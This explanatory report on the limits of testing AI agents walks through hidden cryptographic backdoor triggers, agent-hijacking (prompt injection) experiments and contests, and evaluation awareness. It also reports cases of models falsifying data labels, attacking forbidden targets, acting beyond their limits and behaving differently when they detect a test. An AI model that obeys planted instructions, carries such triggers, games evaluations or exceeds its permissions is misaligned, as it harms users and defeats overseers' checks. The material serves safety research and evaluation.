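"Expected" means averaged over the random selection of tests, and "worst-case" means for whichever of the two agents gives the tester's method the larger error. Suppose one test in 10,000 includes a photograph, but a fifth of live requests do. After 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.05 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.5 percentage points. At 200,000 requests a day, that is an error of about 9,000 requests a day.

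The actual error is about twice Srivastava's figure. A tester who has seen no photograph and must guard against both 0% and 20% can do no better than guess 10%, which is off by 10 points either way. The figure is lower mainly because the proof counts an error only when the guess falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

More tests do help, though slowly:

| Tests drawn from the pool | Chance of at least one photograph | Error of at least |
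|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 3,000 | 26% | 3.7 points |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.8 points |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.25 points |

The middle column comes from applying the rule of three to encountering a trigger instead of seeing a failure. For a trigger that appears in one test in 1,000, Srivastava reports that testers need 1,000 tests on average to encounter it, 2,996 for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Even when a test contains the trigger, the grader still has to notice that the agent skipped the check.

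A tester who suspected that photographs mattered could find this flaw in an afternoon by writing 20 requests with photographs, instead of drawing 30,000 tests. The bound applies to a tester who has no such suspicion and keeps drawing from a pool that somebody else put together.

### Testers who choose their questions

Red teamers read the agent's replies and pick the next attack accordingly. Srivastava has a separate theorem for these adaptive testers, and its bound is far weaker:

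$$\text{worst-case expected error} \ge \frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

The formula no longer includes the production share $\delta$. With the same numbers as before, the bound is about 0.002 percentage points, or four or five requests a day instead of 9,000.

The bound is so small because the trigger has to be hidden from someone who is hunting for it. Srivastava scatters the trigger at random over all possible inputs, so a tester has no pattern to follow and each new question has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of hitting it. Live requests have that same chance on average, so the trigger is as rare in production as in testing. The photograph flaw is common in production because it follows a pattern, which a tester might guess.

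Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that can be common in production but practically impossible for testers to find. The construction relies on a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input contains two numbers, and the model misbehaves only if applying the function to the second number gives the first. A tester who tries random pairs will almost never find a match. Someone with the key can produce a match every time, so if all production traffic comes from that person, $\delta$ is 1. No tester with realistic computing power can then distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than by guessing at random.

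This result holds only if the tester cannot compute the function. Otherwise the tester could pick any second number, calculate the first and send the pair. It also assumes that such functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. For the shop, the equivalent would be a developer hiding the check in the model and accomplices sending refund requests with matching codes. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also treat a cryptographically hidden backdoor as the extreme case. They add that ordinary weaknesses survive long testing too, citing how users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation.

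The bound for random testing in Srivastava's single-author preprint uses Le Cam's two-point method, a standard tool in statistics, and a reader can check it by hand. It is mostly unknown whether any tester can do as well as the paper's bounds allow. The extension to triggers that only partly change the model's answers looks unreliable, because its formula for adaptive testers falls to zero in the case where it should reproduce the main theorem.

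### How closely real agents fit the argument

Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. The argument needs an agent that answers exactly as a safe agent would whenever the trigger is absent, and ordinary faults are probably not so contained. An agent that skips the identity check for photographs may well skip it for screenshots and scanned documents too, which gives a tester more chances to find the problem. Existing defences against planted triggers look for similar signs, such as unusual clusters in a model's internal activity, and an accidental flaw would not be designed to evade them as Srivastava's construction is.

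A trigger that is rare in testing but common in production is much more plausible. Srivastava gives the examples of a chatbot whose testers saw almost no abusive language and a self-driving car tested in mild weather, then sold to someone who lives with snow. Nobody deliberately hid the trigger in either case. But a common trigger also appears soon after release. If a fifth of requests include a photograph, the shop will receive one within seconds, and somebody only has to notice what the agent did with it. A flaw that stays hidden for months is more likely to have a trigger that is rare in production too, or to be hard for graders to recognise.

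The worst trigger would be the absence of any sign of a test. Then $\varepsilon$ is zero, and $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ stays at 1 however many tests are run. If the agent failed on every live request, the bound on the error would still be 25 percentage points after a million tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related result for agents whose behaviour can depend on signs of testing. A finite set of tests can show that an agent belongs to the group of agents that comply under those tests, but not which member of the group it is. The tests cannot distinguish an agent that has adapted too closely to the wording of test questions from one that behaves well on purpose when it detects a test.

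To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, using ordinary supervised training. The model complied perfectly when the prompt announced an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Because the flaw was created deliberately, this result doesn't show how often normal training produces it. Answering that requires experiments on evaluation awareness.

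In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out which claims follow from a finite number of tests. Suppose the shop operates in 20 countries and wants to know the agent's failure rate in each. If the countries' requests had nothing in common, it would have to test each country separately, which would take about 20 times as many tests as one country. If the requests overlap, it can use a single pool of tests and weight the results, so that a request three times as common in Brazil as in the pool counts three times towards Brazil's estimate. The number of tests then depends mainly on how much the requests overlap, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of countries.

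The photograph example lacks this overlap. If one in five live requests includes a photograph but only one in 10,000 tests in the pool does, the weighting method needs roughly 0.2²/0.0001, or 400, times as many tests as it would if the pool matched live traffic. Adding more photographs to the pool would fix this. But Wu and colleagues assume that the tester already knows all the environments in which the agent will work, and a shop with that knowledge would have included enough photographs from the start.

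Those results are about averages. Wu and colleagues prove that testing generally cannot establish that an agent is correct on every input, even when the tester chooses each test based on earlier results. Suppose each possible request has a 40-bit number, which gives about 1.1 trillion requests, and a program fails on one unbroken range of them. Such a flaw is easy to write because the program only has to check whether the number lies between two limits. Even after choosing and running a million tests, a tester cannot reliably distinguish a program with no failures from one that fails on about 275,000 consecutive requests.

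This is compatible with the rule of three. A million random tests without a failure would establish a ceiling of three failures per million requests. A program that fails on 275,000 of 1.1 trillion requests has a failure rate of one in four million, which is well below that ceiling. The tests support the ceiling but come nowhere near guaranteeing that the program will never fail.

Wu and colleagues prove this for simple logical circuits and expect something similar for language models. They also give an example in which a known structure makes errors easy to find by testing. A parity function computes whether the number of 1s in certain positions of the input is odd or even. A program that computes the wrong parity function gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the error less than once in a million times. Language models have no known structure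 that would spread their errors out in this way.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, answers the still more general impossibility argument that nobody can verify the safety of arbitrary programs. It replies that particular programs can be perfectly predictable, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Engineers reason successfully about much more complicated software every day, largely because they can read the program, which a black-box tester can't do.

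### Looking inside the model

Nobody can yet read a language model as an engineer reads a program, but a developer can train a probe, a small program that examines the model's internal activity and predicts whether a trigger is active. Srivastava measures a probe's quality by $\gamma$ (gamma). This is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, plus the share of ordinary inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A coin toss scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. To estimate the production failure rate to within $r$, with a probability of error of at most $\eta$, Srivastava's theorem requires

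$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from testing and the same number from production. The trigger's rarity in testing no longer appears, which is the attraction of the method. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, $\gamma$ is 0.8. Estimating the refund agent's failure rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would then take about 1.5 million samples of each kind, or nearly eight days of the shop's traffic.

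Before launch there is no live traffic. A company could substitute requests it believes are similar, but this adds error. If the substitute differs from live traffic by 5% in total variation, a standard measure of the difference between two mixes, the estimate could be off by up to another five percentage points. After launch the probe may be unnecessary, because by the same kind of calculation, staff could estimate the failure rate directly to within one percentage point by grading about 18,400 randomly chosen live requests. A probe is most useful when live requests are plentiful and grading them is expensive.

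The probe theorem is also the least finished part of the paper. Its proof contains an abandoned calculation, and its correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general because one step treats averages within groups as totals. Suppose a 90% probe is used on the flawed refund agent, which fails on the 20% of requests that include photographs. Even with unlimited data, the formula would give a failure rate of about 11% instead of 20%. The probe can still estimate how often the trigger is active in production, because that part of the derivation holds. But the 1.5 million figure is not a sound basis for a testing budget.

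In practice, developers also need examples of a trigger to train a probe for it and to measure how often the probe is right, and they have none for a trigger they have never seen. A buyer who can use the model only through a supplier's website can't run a probe at all.

### Proving what the agent cannot do

The limits above concern what a tester can learn about an agent's behaviour. The shop can avoid many of them by restricting what the agent can do, for example with payment software that rejects any refund above $100. That cap holds even if the model contains a hidden trigger. To confirm the cap, an auditor has to check the payment software and the agent's permissions, which is much less work than checking the model.

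*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an attestation as a verifiable claim that another party can use without taking the issuer's word for it. The claim can be about an agent's permissions or model version. An attested permission list can support a guarantee about the agent's actions if the software enforces the list. Attesting a test score doesn't make the score a guarantee of how the agent will behave.

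*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should plan freely but have no authority to carry out irreversible actions, such as prescribing medicine. The system would first require independent evidence that the action is justified. In the shop, the payment software might release a refund only when the warehouse has recorded the return of the goods. A convincing photograph of a receipt would then not be enough to get a refund, but the shop would depend on the warehouse's records.

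Even simple limits can be hard to enforce. With a cap of $100 per refund, 200,000 wrong refunds a day would still cost the shop $20 million, so it also wants a daily total. Suppose it sets that total at $50,000 and runs 20 copies of the agent, each with a signed token that permits $50,000 of refunds a day. The copies could then refund $1 million between them. Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, points out that a signed token alone cannot enforce a shared budget or safely handle a payment that the agent retries. Schrock proposes reserving the money before the agent acts and reconciling the records afterwards. The proposal is an individual's draft with no official standing.

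Dalrymple and colleagues want to prove much more than spending limits. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. The shop needs hardly any world model to prove that no refund exceeds $100. To prove that the agent never causes a customer financial harm, the shop would need to define harm and model what happens after each payment.

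Dalrymple and colleagues argue for the approach on the grounds that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that society expects of aircraft or nuclear plants. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. They compare AI with these bridges, but acknowledge that no such theory exists yet for AI. Their ranking of possible specifications runs from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete account of everything humans might want). Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the refund cap, are at level 3. They concede that "harm" is vague, and that an accurate model of human behaviour may be impossible to inspect. For human behaviour, they suggest allowing for a whole range of actions and proving safety for all of them, which is how the refund cap can hold whatever a customer writes.

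Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody must now show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even if they did, software would struggle to get accurate enough data. Dickson therefore urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later reply by one of the original proposal's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques.

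The original paper anticipated part of the objection, arguing that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that in a world model they are at least written down. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $e$ at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-e)^n$.

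This answer is correct, but it leaves open where $e$ comes from. For a 50-step task to have a risk of one in a million, the world model could be wrong only once in 50 million steps. By the rule of three, establishing that by observation alone would take about 150 million steps without an error. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore largely right about world models that have to include customers, banks and fraudsters. The objection is much weaker against a proof about the payment software, whose rules people wrote down when they built it.

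Chip designers already prove that small units, such as the division circuit, are correct, and run randomised tests on the whole chip. The shop could likewise prove that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order, never exceed $100 each, and stay within a daily limit. It would still need tests and live monitoring to find out whether the agent refuses honest customers or tells angry ones to call their bank.

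## Experiments comparing fixed attack lists with attackers who adapt

The payment software enforces its refund cap no matter what a customer writes. But the refund agent might still approve a false claim under the cap, or reveal another customer's address, if an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent reads. Researchers call this agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection. Nobody can prove that a language model will ignore such instructions, so the shop has to test the agent.

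A fixed suite can only contain attacks known when it was written. Developers may have trained the model on those attacks or similar ones. A real attacker starts after the agent has gone live and can change the attack each time it fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had previously been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The researchers attacked each defence with whatever method seemed most likely to beat it, including software that revised its attempts in response to the results and a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time in the new tests. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time.

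Training image recognition models on a fixed set of attacks had also failed to protect them against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current model throughout training did help, but only against the types of attack used.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately used a lot of computing power, so an ordinary fraudster would not achieve 90%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested some of the same defences on a small model and found a smaller gap, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 50% of the time. Both results are still far above the near-zero rates a buyer would have read in the original papers.

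### From 11% to 81% on the same model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran a simpler comparison using agents built on one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best at resisting hijacking at the time. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the tests. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the data it reads while working contain an attacker's instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

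The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the workspace tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had set aside, so the increase can't be due to attacks that worked only on the tasks used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although nobody had designed them for those settings.

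Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so its 81% failure rate is little guide to how current models would perform. The comparison is still useful because the measured rate rose sevenfold, from 11%, while the model stayed the same. A buyer who saw only the 11% figure could not have known that such a rise was possible.

CAISI also broke its results down by the attacker's goal. The average success rate across five tasks was 57%, but this figure weights all five equally, even though they varied widely in success rate and potential harm. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer, had a high success rate. Stealing and deleting the user's files for ransom had a low one, but would do much more damage than another of the five tasks, sending a harmless email to a stranger.

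### Repeated attempts

Most test suites try each attack once, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is

$$1 - (1-0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%$$

At the shop, 100 requests arrive every 43 seconds, so nobody would notice the attempts from their number alone.

Repeated attempts succeed less often than this formula predicts. CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it above 99.9%. Later Claude models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Schneier on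 Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the two newest models in the table.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% (25 attempts) | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% (100 attempts) | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% (200 attempts) | over 99.9% |
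| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15 attempts) | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% (15 attempts) | 3.0% |

The rows come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the models. It shows that a persistent attacker succeeds more often than the one-attempt rate suggests, but less often than the independence formula predicts.

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed in half of the scenarios and none succeed in the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario the attacker will have broken about 49% of them, not 87%. An attacker who can choose will target the weaker half, where 100 attempts succeed 98% of the time. The formula also doesn't account for learning, and an attacker who improves the attack after each failure can exceed even 87%.

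### A competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public hijacking competition hosted by Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. CAISI helped with the analysis. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 frontier models, without knowing which model they were attacking. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

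Participants hijacked every model at least once, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3.2% of the total. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, participants found a working attack in 13 for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

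An earlier Gray Swan contest had similar results. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that attackers broke every agent and caused about one policy violation every 25 chats.

The rates Dziemian and colleagues report average over everyone who took part, including beginners' failures and early drafts of attacks that later worked, so a skilled attacker could do better than 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Calling these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, as they do, is therefore too strong. The conditions did favour attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely do. The organisers had also asked for the developers' additional filters to be off.

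The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the 276 that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 0% (to the nearest percent) worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who built a fixed suite from the Qwen attacks would therefore have given Opus 4.5 a near-perfect score, although people had broken it in more than a third of the scenarios.

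One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Two shops that use different models could therefore lose money to the same attack.

### Results depend on the attacker

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the models have improved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report that attacks reused from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

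The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and assigned a team of 16 AI agents to attack each one, with up to 320 shared tries per scenario. The attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, which was chosen to test whether the model follows planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. They then varied which model ran the attack.

| Defending model | Scenarios resisted, weaker attackers | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
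|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11–17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73–77% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |

The weaker attackers were three Gemini Flash models, with 150 tries each. Against each of them, Gemini 4 Argon had no failures in 100 scenarios, which by the rule of three gives a ceiling of about 3% on its failure rate. A better attacker with the same number of tries broke 13% of the scenarios. The ceiling was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the attackers in the test. A company that tests an agent against this year's attackers can't assume the ceiling will hold once criminals have access to better models.

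The danger to a finished product is probably lower than these results suggest. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its models, and a model is less likely to refuse when the attack's goal is harmless. They also tried a version of their method on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on. With 25 tries per scenario, it succeeded in six scenarios. An existing public attack tool had succeeded in two.

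A system can pass even an adaptive test because the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method for resisting prompt injection, reports tests with an automated attacker that learns from its successes. Against most versions of the system, the attacker scored zero throughout, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness and claims resistance only to fixed attacks. Trying the attacker on a system known to be unsafe, as Kaur recommends, would help show whether such a result reflects a strong defence or a weak attack.

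### Fixes, and differences a buyer can use

Developers use the results of adaptive tests to improve their models. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini to resist attacks that evolve, and reported that fewer attacks then succeeded, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It added that "no model is completely immune". When Dziemian and colleagues reran the contest's attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the next generation, Gemini 3 Pro.

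Anthropic has gone further in browser use, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which similar attackers would succeed. This is a very good result, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

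OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used it to make its models more robust. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, where the user is the attacker. For instructions hidden in data, the average failure rate across OpenAI's tests was 3.77%. Hidden instructions matter more to a shop whose agent reads order notes. If a developer has trained a model against a particular attacker, a low failure rate against that attacker is weaker evidence of how the model will cope with others.

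The differences between models are large enough to help a buyer choose. On Gray Swan's benchmark, according to figures quoted by Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, which published this comparison, has an interest in the result, but Claude models were also the most resistant in the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that a model's general capability does not reliably predict its security, which makes direct comparisons more useful.

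However, buyers need figures for the kind of agent they are buying. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a restricted coding environment, but that on a graphical interface 57.1% of attacks succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, it reports a 7.03% success rate for single attempts in coding, which safeguards reduced to 2.09%. With results this varied, a single headline rate for "prompt injection" means little. The figures don't show that the newer model is worse, because the attackers may well have differed.

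Defences that limit an agent from outside the model may hold up better against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which controls an agent's tool calls in this way. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The paper calls the contrast with other defences suggestive, since it rests on a single hand-made attack. In the workspace setting, Progent also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 56.3% to 28.5%, even though no attack had succeeded there without the defence.

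### Real attackers

People who enter a contest for prize money may be much better at hijacking agents than the people who attack them in production. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected planted instructions that a working browser agent encountered on live websites over about a year, and added some from an older benchmark. It then tested a sample covering 1,024 tasks on agents built on seven models. The instructions succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks when left unchanged. When software could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five.

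So the attacks that agents meet on the web today are mostly weak, and a fixed suite may predict their success quite well. However, the researchers found these instructions with a detector and a list of tell-tale phrases, so the collection would miss any subtle attack that escaped both. The people who planted the instructions were also usually not targeting a particular agent, whereas an agent that pays refunds gives people a reason to study it.

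None of these experiments measures how often attacks arrive, so their success rates alone can't predict how many attacks will succeed in production. Suppose 50 of the shop's 200,000 daily requests contain a planted instruction. At a 2% success rate the shop would have one hijacking a day, and at 80% it would have 40. An attacker who finds a method that works will probably use it again and tell others, so the number of daily attacks would soon rise above 50.

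### Failures without an attacker

Hijacking experiments count a failure only when the agent does what the attacker wanted, so they miss the mistakes it makes with honest customers, such as paying twice after a timeout or misreading the returns policy. In a brief, the America First Policy Institute distinguishes such misbehaviour from hijacking because it needs no attacker and arises from developers' inability to guarantee reliable behaviour. For example, a 0% hijacking rate would not have ruled out Replit's coding assistant deleting a production database, which it did without anyone planting an instruction.

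Defences against hijacking can add to these ordinary failures, as the drop in completed tasks under Progent suggests. Filters can also add to them by flagging harmless content. Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out web pages with planted instructions, and GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model they tried, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. If it wrongly flagged refund requests at the same rate, it would delay around 28,000 honest customers a day.

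## Experiments on models that recognise a test

The hijacking experiments rely on an agent behaving the same way in a test as in live work. The refund agent might not, because a capable model may work out from the made-up customers and tidy order histories that the work isn't real. If that makes it more careful, its 3,000 passed tests show how it behaves when it thinks it is being checked.

Santos-Grueiro created such a model deliberately. For commercial models, we need to know whether the model can tell a test from real use, whether it mentions this in its reasoning, and whether it then acts differently. People often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between detection and behaviour in open models, although it studied behaviour in depth in only one of them.

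### Detecting a test and mentioning it

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models answer this question with accuracy well above chance, and most later work starts from that result. But the question itself suggests the possibility of a test, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have considered that possibility without being asked.

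Researchers can also check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, usually by having a second language model flag remarks such as "this appears to be a test". Developers publish the resulting rates in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. These rates are a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 detected tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being in a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Someone who saw only the rates of unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

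A third method uses probes on the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built probes from pairs of prompts that told a model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, then tested them on real conversations and benchmark questions in six models whose internals are public. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would pick out the benchmark question more than 70% of the time. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading for a prompt was only weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test (the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19).

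That mismatch is hard to interpret. The models may have recognised tests silently, or the probes may have picked up some other difference between benchmark questions and ordinary chat. To find out, researchers would need to know which prompts the models had recognised as tests.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to build a model that would show when it recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a fictional family of AI models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they think they are being evaluated. Further training removed most mentions of tests from the model's reasoning, so that the symbol would mark recognition the reasoning didn't reveal. They then tested ten probes, 22 readings from a tool that translates internal activity into words, and a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. None of these methods reliably predicted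 when the symbol would appear, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

This is discouraging for detecting silent awareness with today's tools, but the symbol is an imperfect label. When the prompt explicitly said that this was an evaluation, the symbol appeared in 94.3% of answers on HarmBench but only 6.3% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, even though the model had presumably read the statement both times. The label may therefore explain part of the poor result, particularly for agents.

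### What recent system cards report

Several recent models say they are being tested more often than earlier models did. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Sonnet 5 than for its predecessors. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared two OpenAI models at the same reasoning setting and found rates of 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's rate rose to 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as it could.

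Part of the increase may come from training. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, compared the rate in successive versions of the open model OLMo 3. It was similar after the first two stages of training and much higher after the last, which rewards answers that a program can verify. They suggest, but didn't test, that a model may learn to anticipate what graders reward and so become better at noticing tests.

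A fall in the rate would not necessarily mean that models recognise fewer tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. A model's failure to mention a test is weaker evidence that it did not recognise one when the model has more of this control.

Apollo's work on Astra shows how a model's awareness of being tested can undermine a precise result. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's rate is narrow, from about 0.10% to 0.27%. But because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned being in a test, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, in either direction.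 Heidari and colleagues note that an outside evaluator of an Anthropic model had earlier declined to give any alignment assessment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning, including harmless remarks, about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, and "oversight gaming" for the narrower case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to measure. One test gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI also found significantly more metagaming in this test than in its simulation of ordinary work. Most of Astra's metagaming was about whether the problem was deliberately impossible, which is different from recognising that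 the easier target was a trap. OpenAI uses a language model to classify runs as oversight gaming from the chain of thought, and acknowledges that this doesn't show the reasoning caused the behaviour, so the model might have left the target alone anyway.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognised the simulation, the test is weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But AISI notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts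 of an environment as simulated before acting outside their limits in real incidents. AISI is running further experiments to find out how much reasoning about simulation affects the model's behaviour.

### Changing awareness and measuring behaviour

Suppose a model refuses more often in runs where it mentions a test. Its awareness of the test may have caused the refusals, or a strange and obviously harmful request may have caused both. To separate these explanations, researchers change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes too.

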